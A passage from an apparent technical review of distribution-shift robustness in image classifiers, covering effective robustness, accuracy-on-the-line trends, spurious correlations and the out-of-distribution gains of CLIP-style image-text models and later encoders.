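DeepAugment with AugMix raises accuracy by 10.7 points on renditions and 7 points on blurry photographs, while accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changes. Even without a trend line, the gain on renditions is clearly more than a general improvement in accuracy. These results refute the hypothesis that synthetic interventions never help with real images.

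The results also depend heavily on the particular version of a method. Adversarial training lowered this ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by nearly five points, whereas the feature-denoising model in the testbed gained almost six points over its own baseline. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 still has the smallest drop in accuracy from ordinary photographs to renditions of any model in the table, but only because its accuracy on the photographs is so low.

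Hendrycks and colleagues found that augmentation does not help everywhere. They trained networks to classify shopfronts in North American Google StreetView images from 2019, then tested them on older images, images from an older camera and images from France. The year and the camera made little difference, but the plain ResNet-50's error rate rose from 27% to 57% on the French images. AugMix lowered the French error rate to 55% and also slightly lowered the in-distribution error rate, while DeepAugment raised both. On a set of clothing photographs that varied in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden, no method did substantially better than expected from its in-distribution score.

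The two groups' measurements therefore agree more than their headline claims do. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to the testbed before publication and confirmed that DeepAugment works there. Hendrycks and colleagues found, as Taori and colleagues had, that augmentation does little for several other natural shifts. A reasonable reading is that distorting the training images makes a network rely less on fine texture and local detail, which helps when the shift changes these features (as in renditions, blur, and perhaps video frames) but doesn't teach the network what a French pharmacy looks like. The referee who preferred ObjectNet suggested a similar distinction, between shifts among ImageNet-like photographs and shifts with an obvious change of style or conditions.

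Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Hendrycks and colleagues count larger models as an aid to robustness because ResNet-152 beats ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues fit their trend to ordinary networks of every size, so the same improvement would normally give a ρ of about zero. Both descriptions are correct, and a user who just wants the best classifier for sketches may prefer Hendrycks and colleagues' measure.

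Corruption benchmarks remain in dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues consider simulated corruptions a sound proxy for real ones, based on the results for blurry photographs. But DeepAugment with AugMix cut the average error by 20 points on simulated blur and by only 7 on real blur, and blur is one of several conditions that such benchmarks simulate. The ranking of methods may carry over to real corruptions while the size of the benefit does not. Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude that robustness has several dimensions and that no single test can represent all of them, which is consistent with the testbed's results.

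### Later testbeds

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) tested 40 models on the same natural shifts at about the same time. Taori and colleagues describe the conclusions as broadly similar to their own. A year later, Miller and colleagues extended the trend to satellite and wildlife images.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated a much larger and more recent collection of 326 ImageNet models. They measured out-of-distribution robustness as the ratio of shifted to reference accuracy, averaged over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets of stylised images, outlines and silhouettes. That ratio tends to rise with ordinary accuracy, so it can substitute for ρ only where the models compared are about equally accurate or where accuracy and the ratio move in opposite directions.

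Adversarial training lowered average in-distribution accuracy from 82% to 74% and raised the ratio of shifted to in-distribution accuracy from 0.60 to 0.63, though the increase in the ratio was not statistically significant. Multiplying the averages gives a shifted accuracy of about 49% before and 47% after, so adversarial training again seems to have improved models' position relative to the trend without a practical gain. Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to adversarial attacks and robustness on the shifted sets.

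Hesse and colleagues' results on extra data are as uneven as those of 2020. Training on the full ImageNet left the ratio at 0.60 for convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet, but raised it from 0.61 to 0.69 for transformers, a newer type that relates all parts of an image to one another. Starting from self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from images without labels, raised the ratio from 0.58 to 0.73, while accuracy rose by only three points. They attribute this partly to the larger datasets such training usually uses. However, two of their best models, both from the Hiera family, used only the standard ImageNet images and still had ratios of 0.74 and 0.76, so extra data may not be the only way to beat the trend on these shifts.

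Architecture may also matter more than it seemed to in 2020. Taori and colleagues found no substantial effect, but their testbed had no vision transformers, which first appeared that year. In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, transformers and recent convolutional networks of similar size have the same average accuracy, 81%, but ratios of 0.62 and 0.54, respectively. That difference would amount to six or seven points of accuracy on the shifted images. Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they could not hold everything else about the two groups constant.

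One of their results looks odd, because three modern training recipes left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged but cut the ratio from 0.52 to about 0.3 and reduced accuracy on corrupted images to a few per cent. If the result is correct, a training recipe can push a model far below the trend. But a fault in the evaluation could also cause such a large drop, so the result needs an independent check.

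Studies of other shifts give mixed results. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests models on shifts such as snow or a cartoon style at increasing strengths, and reports that larger models hold up better partly because they are more accurate to begin with. The models' ranking sometimes changes as the shift gets stronger, so testing at only one strength can be misleading. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that some augmentation methods beat much larger models when networks started from ImageNet-trained weights and the training data contained no misleading cue. The methods had no such advantage when networks were trained from scratch.

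Label errors complicate these results. Taori and colleagues chose natural test sets that people had reviewed, assuming that the labels were correct. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the predictions of 103 classifiers with newer human relabellings. About 11% of the labels in ImageNet's own validation set were wrong. Of the ImageNetV2 images that all 66 ordinary supervised classifiers got wrong, 67% had a wrong label. ImageNet-A had an estimated label error rate of 10%, no worse than ImageNet's. In ImageNet-Hard, a later set built from images that one model had persistently misclassified, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label. Even so, scoring the models against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. Label errors probably do not undermine the ten-point gains on ImageNet-R, but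 the gains of one or two points from extra data on ImageNetV2 are small enough for such errors to matter.

The trend is also less uniform than the ImageNet results suggest. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of in-distribution and shifted datasets. In-distribution and shifted accuracy tended to rise together, but the form of the relationship depended largely on the dataset.

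## Shifts on which accuracy gives no reliable baseline

Effective robustness needs a trend to measure against. If ordinary models with the same reference accuracy get very different scores on the shifted test set, β(x) is only an average of those scores, and a model's distance from it may be due to chance in training. In 2021 Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models to find where the trend holds and where it fails. The models ranged from deep networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, and the tasks were mostly image tasks outside ImageNet. The table shows how well a straight line fits the results on the probit scale.

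| Training data | Shifted test set | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same ten categories drawn from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst-scoring region | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | Changed lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
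| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | A new hospital | No clear trend |

The trend evidently extends beyond ImageNet and careful repeats of an old test set. The satellite images come from an actual application, with up to 16 years between training and test images, and the trend fits them nearly as well as it fits ImageNetV2.

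The accuracy trend fails most clearly on Camelyon17, where the task is to tell whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour and the new hospital stains and scans its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. If someone fitted a line anyway and it predicted 75% for these models, ordinary models would have ρ values from −25 to +20. An intervention with a ρ of +10, which would be exceptional on ImageNetV2, would then not show that the intervention had helped. Relative robustness, τ, is the safer measure here because it needs no trend, provided it compares averages over many training runs.

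### What pretraining did

On two of the shifts with a tight trend, pretraining only moved models along the trend line, as changes in size or training time do. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or FMoW were more accurate on both the in-distribution and shifted test sets, but they stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch.

On iWildCam the pretrained networks formed a separate trend, and its position also depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. A pretrained network's ρ therefore depends on which networks make up the baseline. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that networks learn to handle new viewpoints from ImageNet's varied camera angles and not from the wildlife camera images. This would help less with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

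ImageNet networks also deviated from the CIFAR-10 trend when they classified CIFAR-10 images with no further training. Their scores on CIFAR-10 and its repeated test set were closer together, which suggests that training on CIFAR-10 causes part of the usual drop. On Camelyon17, pretraining did not make the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy tighter. Strong data augmentation considerably reduced the spread of scores at the new hospital but did not eliminate it.

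### Why a trend appears, and what breaks it

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces a straight line. Each image is a list of d numbers, and the images of two classes form two round clouds with spread σ, centred on opposite sides of the origin. A linear classifier tells the clouds apart along some direction θ. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by a and the spread by g. It also moves the centres by a distance c, in opposite senses, along a random direction Δ. For any such classifier, in slightly simplified notation,

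probit(shifted accuracy) = (a/g) · probit(reference accuracy) + (c/gσ) · cos φ

where φ is the angle between θ and Δ. The term with a/g is the accuracy trend, and the term with cos φ is the departure from it, or effective robustness in probit units. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so cos φ is close to zero for every classifier, however its developer trained it.

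Under the equation, pretraining could also lift a classifier off the line if the data contained information about Δ, so that θ leaned towards it. A shift can also break the trend by changing how the pixels vary together, which the theoretical model assumes stays the same up to scale. Miller and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by replacing ordinary Gaussian noise with noise whose pixels vary together as they do in CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The theoretical model treats images as round clouds, which real images are not, but its prediction was correct in this test.

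A third possibility is that Δ points against something the classifiers have learned, rather than being random. This happens when a cue that helps on the training data causes errors on the shifted data. Classifiers that rely more on the cue then have higher reference accuracy and a more negative cos φ, so the trend can slope downwards.

### When more accurate models do worse

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found downward slopes on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, with ten further seeds. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The differences in accuracy on the familiar hospitals were small, and some of the patterns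 are visible only in enlarged plots. To get a wider range, they also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. Among these, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar ones and then clearly fell.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations between reference and shifted accuracy because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes were replaced by a vertical streak like one that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The usual practice of keeping the version with the best reference accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards versions that do better under the shift. On Waterbirds, where a bird's background usually matches its type, the versions with the best reference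 accuracy and the best shifted accuracy often came from different points in the same training run. Teney and colleagues also found some inverse correlation on four of five additional datasets.

This is a reasonable worry about the ImageNet testbed, which consists largely of finished models that their developers had tuned for ImageNet accuracy. But it cannot explain the trend in general, because Miller and colleagues' partly trained networks lay on the same line as the finished ones in both CIFAR-10 and FMoW.

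An inverse trend would also change which interventions have a positive ρ. Suppose stopping training early on Camelyon17 lowers reference accuracy by one point and raises accuracy at the new hospital by five, so τ is +5. A hospital might accept that tradeoff. But if the baseline is the downward line, the model has only moved along it and ρ is zero. The change would then fail Taori and colleagues' requirement that both ρ and τ be positive, even though it is useful.

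The relationship can also bend. Liang and colleagues, in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models per dataset on a mixture of 90% majority and 10% minority images, for instance cats that are mostly indoors and dogs that are mostly outdoors, with a few exceptions. Their shifted test set contained equal numbers of both kinds, so that

- reference accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy
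- shifted accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

A hypothetical model with 98% accuracy on the majority and 50% on the minority would get 93.2% on the reference set and 74% on the shifted one. A model with 92% and 85% would get 91.3% and 88.5%. The second model is about two points worse on the reference set but more than 14 points better on the shifted one. Liang and colleagues found that, in some ranges, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy. Strengthening the spurious correlation in the training data made the curve more pronounced. A straight baseline fitted to such a curve would give ordinary models positive or negative ρ depending on where they lie along it.

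Methods that estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted data have the same problem. Liang and colleagues found that estimates based on how often models agree are systematically too high when the training data contain a spurious correlation. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, reports that they fail on groups defined by a strong spurious correlation but work tolerably well on groups without one.

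Wrong labels are another possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise and nuisance features, which carry no information about the class, can together make the correlation negative. Roughly, a model that fits a mislabelled training image has to link the wrong label to some feature of the image, which can be a nuisance feature. This may do little harm on familiar data but can cause errors once those features change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under such conditions. Label noise alone does not guarantee a negative correlation in practice. ImageNet's validation set contains wrong labels, and if its training set does too, the trend on ImageNetV2 holds despite them.

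### Whether the benchmarks are to blame

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that ordinary training, when carefully tuned, matched the best specialised robustness methods on all seven datasets of their DomainBed suite. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation based on spurious correlations in the training data. Stanford HAI's article about their work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube gains reference accuracy but will miss untreated patients. A test set exposes this failure only if the tube stops predicting the diagnosis there. In an earlier workshop paper,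 *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, members of the same group wrote that the shift must reverse the correlation or weaken it sufficiently.

Salaudeen and colleagues prove that the strong positive trend disappears when the condition holds, so a test set with such a trend doesn't meet the condition. They audited datasets from DomainBed and a second suite, WILDS, and found that most still show the trend. They call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. *Spawrious* (2023) had already raised a similar objection to FMoW, whose later test images do not reverse the spurious correlations of the training images. FMoW also shows one of the tightest trends in Miller and colleagues' results.

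If this is right, the finding that almost nothing beats the trend depends partly on the test sets used. An intervention that stops a model from using a cue cannot gain accuracy on a test where the cue still works, and may well lose some.

ImageNet models use cues that the common shifted test sets were not built to expose. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that they use a transparent watermark as a cue for the category "carton". Adding a watermark to the validation images lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average, and lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

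ObjectNet is a harder case for the argument. Its random backgrounds and viewpoints greatly reduce models' accuracy, yet the trend there is still tight. This is probably because ordinary models depend on familiar settings to a similar degree, so removing those settings lowers every score and leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. A positive trend then shows that whatever makes one model more accurate than another mostly survives the shift, but it doesn't rule out weaknesses that the models share. An intervention that fixed a shared weakness could still score far above the ObjectNet trend. Most interventions in the 2020 testbed did not, although adversarial training and augmentation don't specifically target backgrounds.

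Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and colleagues advise preferring benchmarks without a positive trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. This advice is sensible only as a first filter, because lacking the trend isn't enough to make a benchmark good. For example, Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 breaks the trend without reversing the relationship between any obvious cue and the label.

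### Searching for hidden failures

A second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), tested whether a positive trend can conceal harm from spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used an optimiser, OODSelect, to search the shifted test set for images on which more accurate models do worse. They then measured the correlation on models not used in the search.

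For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 shifted images but −0.60 over a selected 55,000 of them. The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or below made up about 41% of the images from one Camelyon17 hospital, 30% of VLCS (photographs from several older datasets), 25% of Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) and only 6% of PACS, where the shifted images are sketches. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlations. They also appeared, somewhat more weakly, when one family of architectures was used to select the images and another to test them.

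This is good evidence that an average can hide large groups of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse under shift, but weaker evidence that spurious correlations are the reason. If two hospitals apply the label "no finding" differently, a model that has learned the first hospital's practice more closely will disagree more often with the second's labels, even if it doesn't rely on a spurious cue such as a chest tube. The selected X-rays are also hard to characterise. One group of pleural conditions made up 68% of them, against 61% of the full set, and automatic descriptions of the selected images in other datasets were not consistent. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the positive trend is "often" an artifact of pooling dissimilar images, and in the published abstract that it "can be" one.

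They also set a low threshold for a positive trend, counting any correlation above 0.3, which corresponds to an R² of 0.09. The ImageNetV2 trend used to measure effective robustness has an R² above 0.99, and even the full X-ray set has an R² of only 0.74. They did not search ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so their work does not show how much of those trends would survive the same search.

Salaudeen and colleagues themselves discuss a different objection, that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on the shifted data as a whole. That seems correct if the goal is the highest average accuracy in the new setting. But the model with the higher average can be less accurate for some groups of patients, which is a reason to report accuracy for those groups as well as ρ.

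### How interventions do when the cue really reverses

Robustness methods have a mixed record even when the test reverses a cue, which suggests that unsuitable benchmarks don't fully explain their failures. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits tinted so that colour predicts the label. According to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), neither ordinary training nor any of the standard methods in DomainBed exceeded 10.5% accuracy when the test reversed the link between colour and label, far below random guessing. The paper's own method scored about 50 points higher, where label noise caps accuracy at 75%. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), specialised methods significantly beat ordinary training only when the artificial correlation was extreme, and even then they remained far behind a model trained without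 that correlation.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a rival explanation for the lack of progress on DomainBed. Existing methods can remove a cue that is simple and changes strongly between training environments, such as colour, but the cues in DomainBed may be too subtle and complicated to isolate from the available data. If so, the benchmark could contain harmful correlations that these methods cannot find. More data can also make the methods less necessary. In a milder version of Colored MNIST, a method that targets colour beat ordinary training by 5.5 points with 500 training images and by 1.5 points with 2,000.

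The benchmarks therefore probably miss some real gains, but the standard methods have done too poorly on reversed cues for this to explain most of the failures. The inverse pattern also seems to depend on a model's training data. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on images and text, without further training on these datasets, accuracy on the selected images again rose with reference accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They caution against reading this as robustness. Both sets of images may be equally unfamiliar to such a model, or both may have been in its training data, since many of these datasets are public.

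## How contrastive image-text models rose above the trend

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on web images and their accompanying text rather than on images sorted into categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) showed that CLIP did far better on shifted test sets than ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy. This was true even on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, where the interventions in the 2020 testbed had gained very little.

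### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. The image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns each caption into a list with the same number of entries. CLIP treats both lists as vectors and scales them to length 1, so their dot product measures how similar they are, with a maximum of 1. Each training step uses a batch of images with their captions. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking out which of 32,768 pieces of text belongs to a given image.

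Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, write out the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Let x_i be the i-th image in a batch of B pairs, y_i its caption, F the image encoder and G the text encoder. The score for image i and caption j is

A_ij = exp(F(x_i) · G(y_j) / T)

and the loss has two halves:

image-to-text loss = −(1/B) Σ_i ln(A_ii / Σ_k A_ik)

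text-to-image loss = −(1/B) Σ_i ln(A_ii / Σ_k A_ki)

loss = (image-to-text loss + text-to-image loss) / 2

The fraction in the first half is the true caption's share of an image's total score over all captions in the batch. The fraction in the second half is the true image's share of a caption's total score over all images. Training increases these shares by raising the similarity of true pairs and lowering that of false ones, which is why the method is called contrastive. If all scores were equal, every share would be 1/32,768 and the loss would be about 10.4. If every share were one half, the loss would be about 0.69.

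The temperature T sets how much small differences in similarity count. In ALIGN, a similar model from Google, it settled at about 1/64. At that value, a caption whose dot product with the image is 0.05 higher gets about 25 times the score. Larger batches make the task harder because they contain more wrong captions, and this appears to help. When Pham and colleagues raised the batch size from 4,096 to 32,768 with the same total number of examples, the ImageNet accuracy of one of their models rose from 64.8% to 70.1%.

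To classify an image, a user writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a tortoise", and runs the descriptions through the text encoder. The model predicts the category whose description is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task, though it may still have seen the categories in training. Pham and colleagues give the example of a web photo with the file name "my_golden_retriever.jpg", which teaches a model the name of the breed much as a label would.

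### Results at equal ImageNet accuracy

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy. The table's last column, calculated from the changes they report, is for CLIP with a classifier fitted to ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference | CLIP with fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 | 85.4% |
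| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 | 68.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 | 75.2% |

The logit of 76.2% is 1.164, so the fit by Andreassen and colleagues predicts a logit of 0.9225 × 1.164 − 0.4896 = 0.584 on ImageNetV2, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64.2%. The ResNet-101 scored almost exactly that. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its ρ is +5.9 points, nearly three times the 2.1 of the ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories. If the ResNet-101 is also close to the trend on the other test sets, the differences in the table are roughly CLIP's ρ there too.

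Some of these differences are weaker evidence than others. The 74-point difference on ImageNet-A is inflated because its images were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, which makes them especially hard for a similar network like ResNet-101. On ImageNet-R, CLIP scores higher than it does on ImageNet, but even a ResNet-50 scores higher on ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories than CLIP does on the renditions. CLIP's result therefore doesn't mean that it recognises drawings better than photographs. Pham and colleagues suggest that art tends to show its subject without clutter, which may contribute, but the choice of categories could explain the difference by itself.

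Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. On the two shifted sets that cover all 1,000 categories, it closes 49% of the gap for ImageNetV2 (a drop of 6.1 points instead of 11.9) and 69% for ImageNet-Sketch.

The practical benefit is smallest on ImageNetV2. By the same fit, an ordinary model with about 81% accuracy on ImageNet would match CLIP's 70.1% on ImageNetV2, and such models already existed. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models were more accurate than their standard counterparts on every natural shift tested except ImageNetV2. CLIP generally did not improve robustness on the benchmark's other tests, so its gain seems specific to natural shifts.

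### What fitting a classifier to ImageNet did

The text descriptions act as a classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. Radford and colleagues kept the encoder unchanged but replaced the descriptions with a logistic regression, fitted to CLIP's image features on the labelled ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, which they equate to about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy over seven natural shifts fell by about one point.

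The average combines two different effects. On ImageNetV2, accuracy rose by 5.8 points, but the trend predicts 75.8% for a model with 85.4% on ImageNet, so ρ fell from +5.9 to about +0.1. The fitted classifier is more accurate on both test sets but has lost its lead over ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy. On the sketches, renditions, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, its accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points. Apparently much of what the classifier learned from the labels applies only to images collected the way ImageNet's were.

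Radford and colleagues conclude that the gain in effective robustness almost entirely disappears in the fully supervised setting. This is fair for ImageNetV2 but too strong for the renditions in ImageNet-R. The fitted classifier still scored 84% on ImageNet-R, whereas Pham and colleagues report 74.9% for NoisyStudent, despite its higher ImageNet accuracy of 88.4%.

Robustness fell less when the classifier was fitted with less labelled data. With 16 labelled images per category, a classifier fitted on CLIP's features matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate under distribution shift. Both use the same encoder, so the difference must come from how the classifier was made.

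OpenAI compares ordinary models to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers, and presents the fitted classifier as a test of this idea. The result is consistent with the idea, but Radford and colleagues caution against concluding that training on ImageNet causes the robustness gap, since CLIP's large and varied training data or its use of language might matter as much.

CLIP's developers also tried writing new category descriptions for each test set. This raised average effective robustness by 5 points, but nearly all of the gain came from the two video sets, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. An ImageNet model can only recognise a "person" in YouTube frames through the categories of baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Being able to rename categories is an advantage of CLIP, but the resulting gain is little evidence of how well the encoder handles unfamiliar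 images.

### ALIGN, LiT and BASIC

CLIP's result soon held for three Google models as well. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALIGN, which was trained on 1.8 billion images paired with barely filtered web text. Its image encoder is an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, while the best CLIP model uses a vision transformer.

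In *LiT*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) froze an image encoder pretrained on three billion labelled JFT images and trained only a text encoder, on four billion image-text pairs. Pham and colleagues scaled up furthest with BASIC, a three-billion-parameter model that they trained on 6.6 billion pairs. Five billion of those pairs came from JFT, and they made the captions by joining each image's category labels with "and".

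| Zero-shot model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2% | 70.1% | +5.9 | 88.9% | 72.3% |
| ALIGN | 76.4% | 70.1% | +5.7 | 92.2% | 72.2% |
| LiT | 85.2% | 79.8% | +4.3 | 94.9% | 82.5% |
| BASIC | 85.7% | 80.6% | +4.4 | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| LiT, public data only | 75.7% | 66.6% | +3.0 | 60.4% | 54.5% |

The ρ values use the same fit as before. On ImageNetV2, the first four models are all between 0.25 and 0.27 logits above the trend, even though their encoders and training data are very different. LiT and BASIC seem less robust than CLIP there only because of the percentage scale.

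The last row is a version of LiT with an image encoder trained on the full ImageNet database and a text encoder trained on public image-text pairs. Like CLIP, it classifies zero-shot, and its ImageNet accuracy is almost the same, but it scores 28 points lower on ImageNet-R and 18 points lower on ObjectNet. Zero-shot classification alone evidently doesn't explain all of CLIP's robustness gain. This LiT model still scores well above a ResNet-50, which gets 36.1% on ImageNet-R and 26.5% on ObjectNet.

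Zhai and colleagues report ObjectNet results for two uses of the large LiT model's pretrained image encoder. Accuracy was 70.5% after they fine-tuned the encoder on ImageNet and 82.5% when they kept it frozen and used text descriptions. The encoder had learned from labels, not captions, so captions may not be necessary for robust image features.

Pham and colleagues also continued training BASIC on 1% to 50% of ImageNet's labelled images, using the category names as captions and keeping the contrastive loss. Accuracy rose on ImageNet but fell on most of the shifted sets. In the worst case, a gain of 3 points on ImageNet came with a loss of 8.3 points on ImageNet-R. A model can therefore lose robustness when trained on ImageNet's labels, even if it still classifies by text. They warn that their analysis is correlational, not causal.

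### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

*DINOv3* (2025) compares recent image-text encoders (Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2), which learn from captions in the style of CLIP, with self-supervised encoders trained on images alone (the DINO models and Franca). The researchers froze each encoder and fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet, so the scores are comparable to those of CLIP's fitted classifier, not to zero-shot scores.

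| Encoder | Learns from | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Images and text | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
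| Franca | Images | 84.8% | 75.3% | 67.6% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 54.5% |

The best image-only encoders now nearly match the best image-text encoders. DINOv3 is within about two points of Perception Encoder on every test set and ahead of SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, although it needed a much larger network of seven billion parameters. On ImageNetV2 the three differ by 0.2 points, well within sampling error. Other test sets still show clear differences between encoders. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by only 1.1 points on ImageNet, but by 10 on ImageNet-R and almost 13 on ObjectNet.

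Effective robustness is hard to calculate for such accurate models. The logit fit gives the top three models a ρ of +0.3 to +1.4 on ImageNetV2, while Recht and colleagues' linear fit gives +2.7 to +3.5. We can't use ordinary models to determine which fit is right, because there were hardly any at 88% or 89% accuracy to serve as a baseline. According to Pham and colleagues, the best model trained only on ImageNet reached 87.1% in 2021.

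Zero-shot BASIC, from 2021, still beats all three of these fitted classifiers on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, though it is about three points behind them on ImageNet. This is consistent with the idea that fitting to ImageNet reduces accuracy under larger shifts, but BASIC also differs from the three classifiers in size and training data.

*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) reports a small advantage for image-text encoders. It tests classifiers fitted with 16 ImageNet images per category on four shifted sets. Average accuracy was 82.8% with a large Perception Encoder, against 61.6% for the best published method based on CLIP. Adding DINOv3's features lowered accuracy on all four sets, to an average of 81.8%, although it slightly improved accuracy on unshifted data.

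*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also shows progress among image-text models, with SigLIP 2 holding up better than CLIP in nearly every test. A CLIP variant designed for robustness scored 34% on ImageNet-A, lower than the ordinary CLIP it was compared with.

### Several changes at once

CLIP's results showed that a model could rise far above the trend, but not why. Compared with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, CLIP changed at least six things together:

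- the amount of data, 400 million images instead of 1.2 million
- the source of the data, the web at large instead of photographs collected for fixed categories
- captions instead of category labels during training
- text descriptions instead of a fitted classifier at test time
- the contrastive loss
- the architecture, a vision transformer in the most accurate versions

Architecture is the least likely cause. Fang and colleagues point out that Radford and colleagues had already varied the type and size of the network without affecting CLIP's robustness, and ALIGN's convolutional encoder did equally well. The amount of data seems an unlikely cause by itself, because networks trained on random fractions of ImageNet had stayed on the trend. The remaining four changes are harder to separate. For instance, captions made it practical to train on so many kinds of web images, because nobody had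 to sort them into categories.

Separating them requires training new models with one change at a time. Outsiders could not do this with CLIP's own data because OpenAI has not released it. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that independent researchers also have to trust OpenAI's check for test images in the training set. Researchers usually used two public collections instead.

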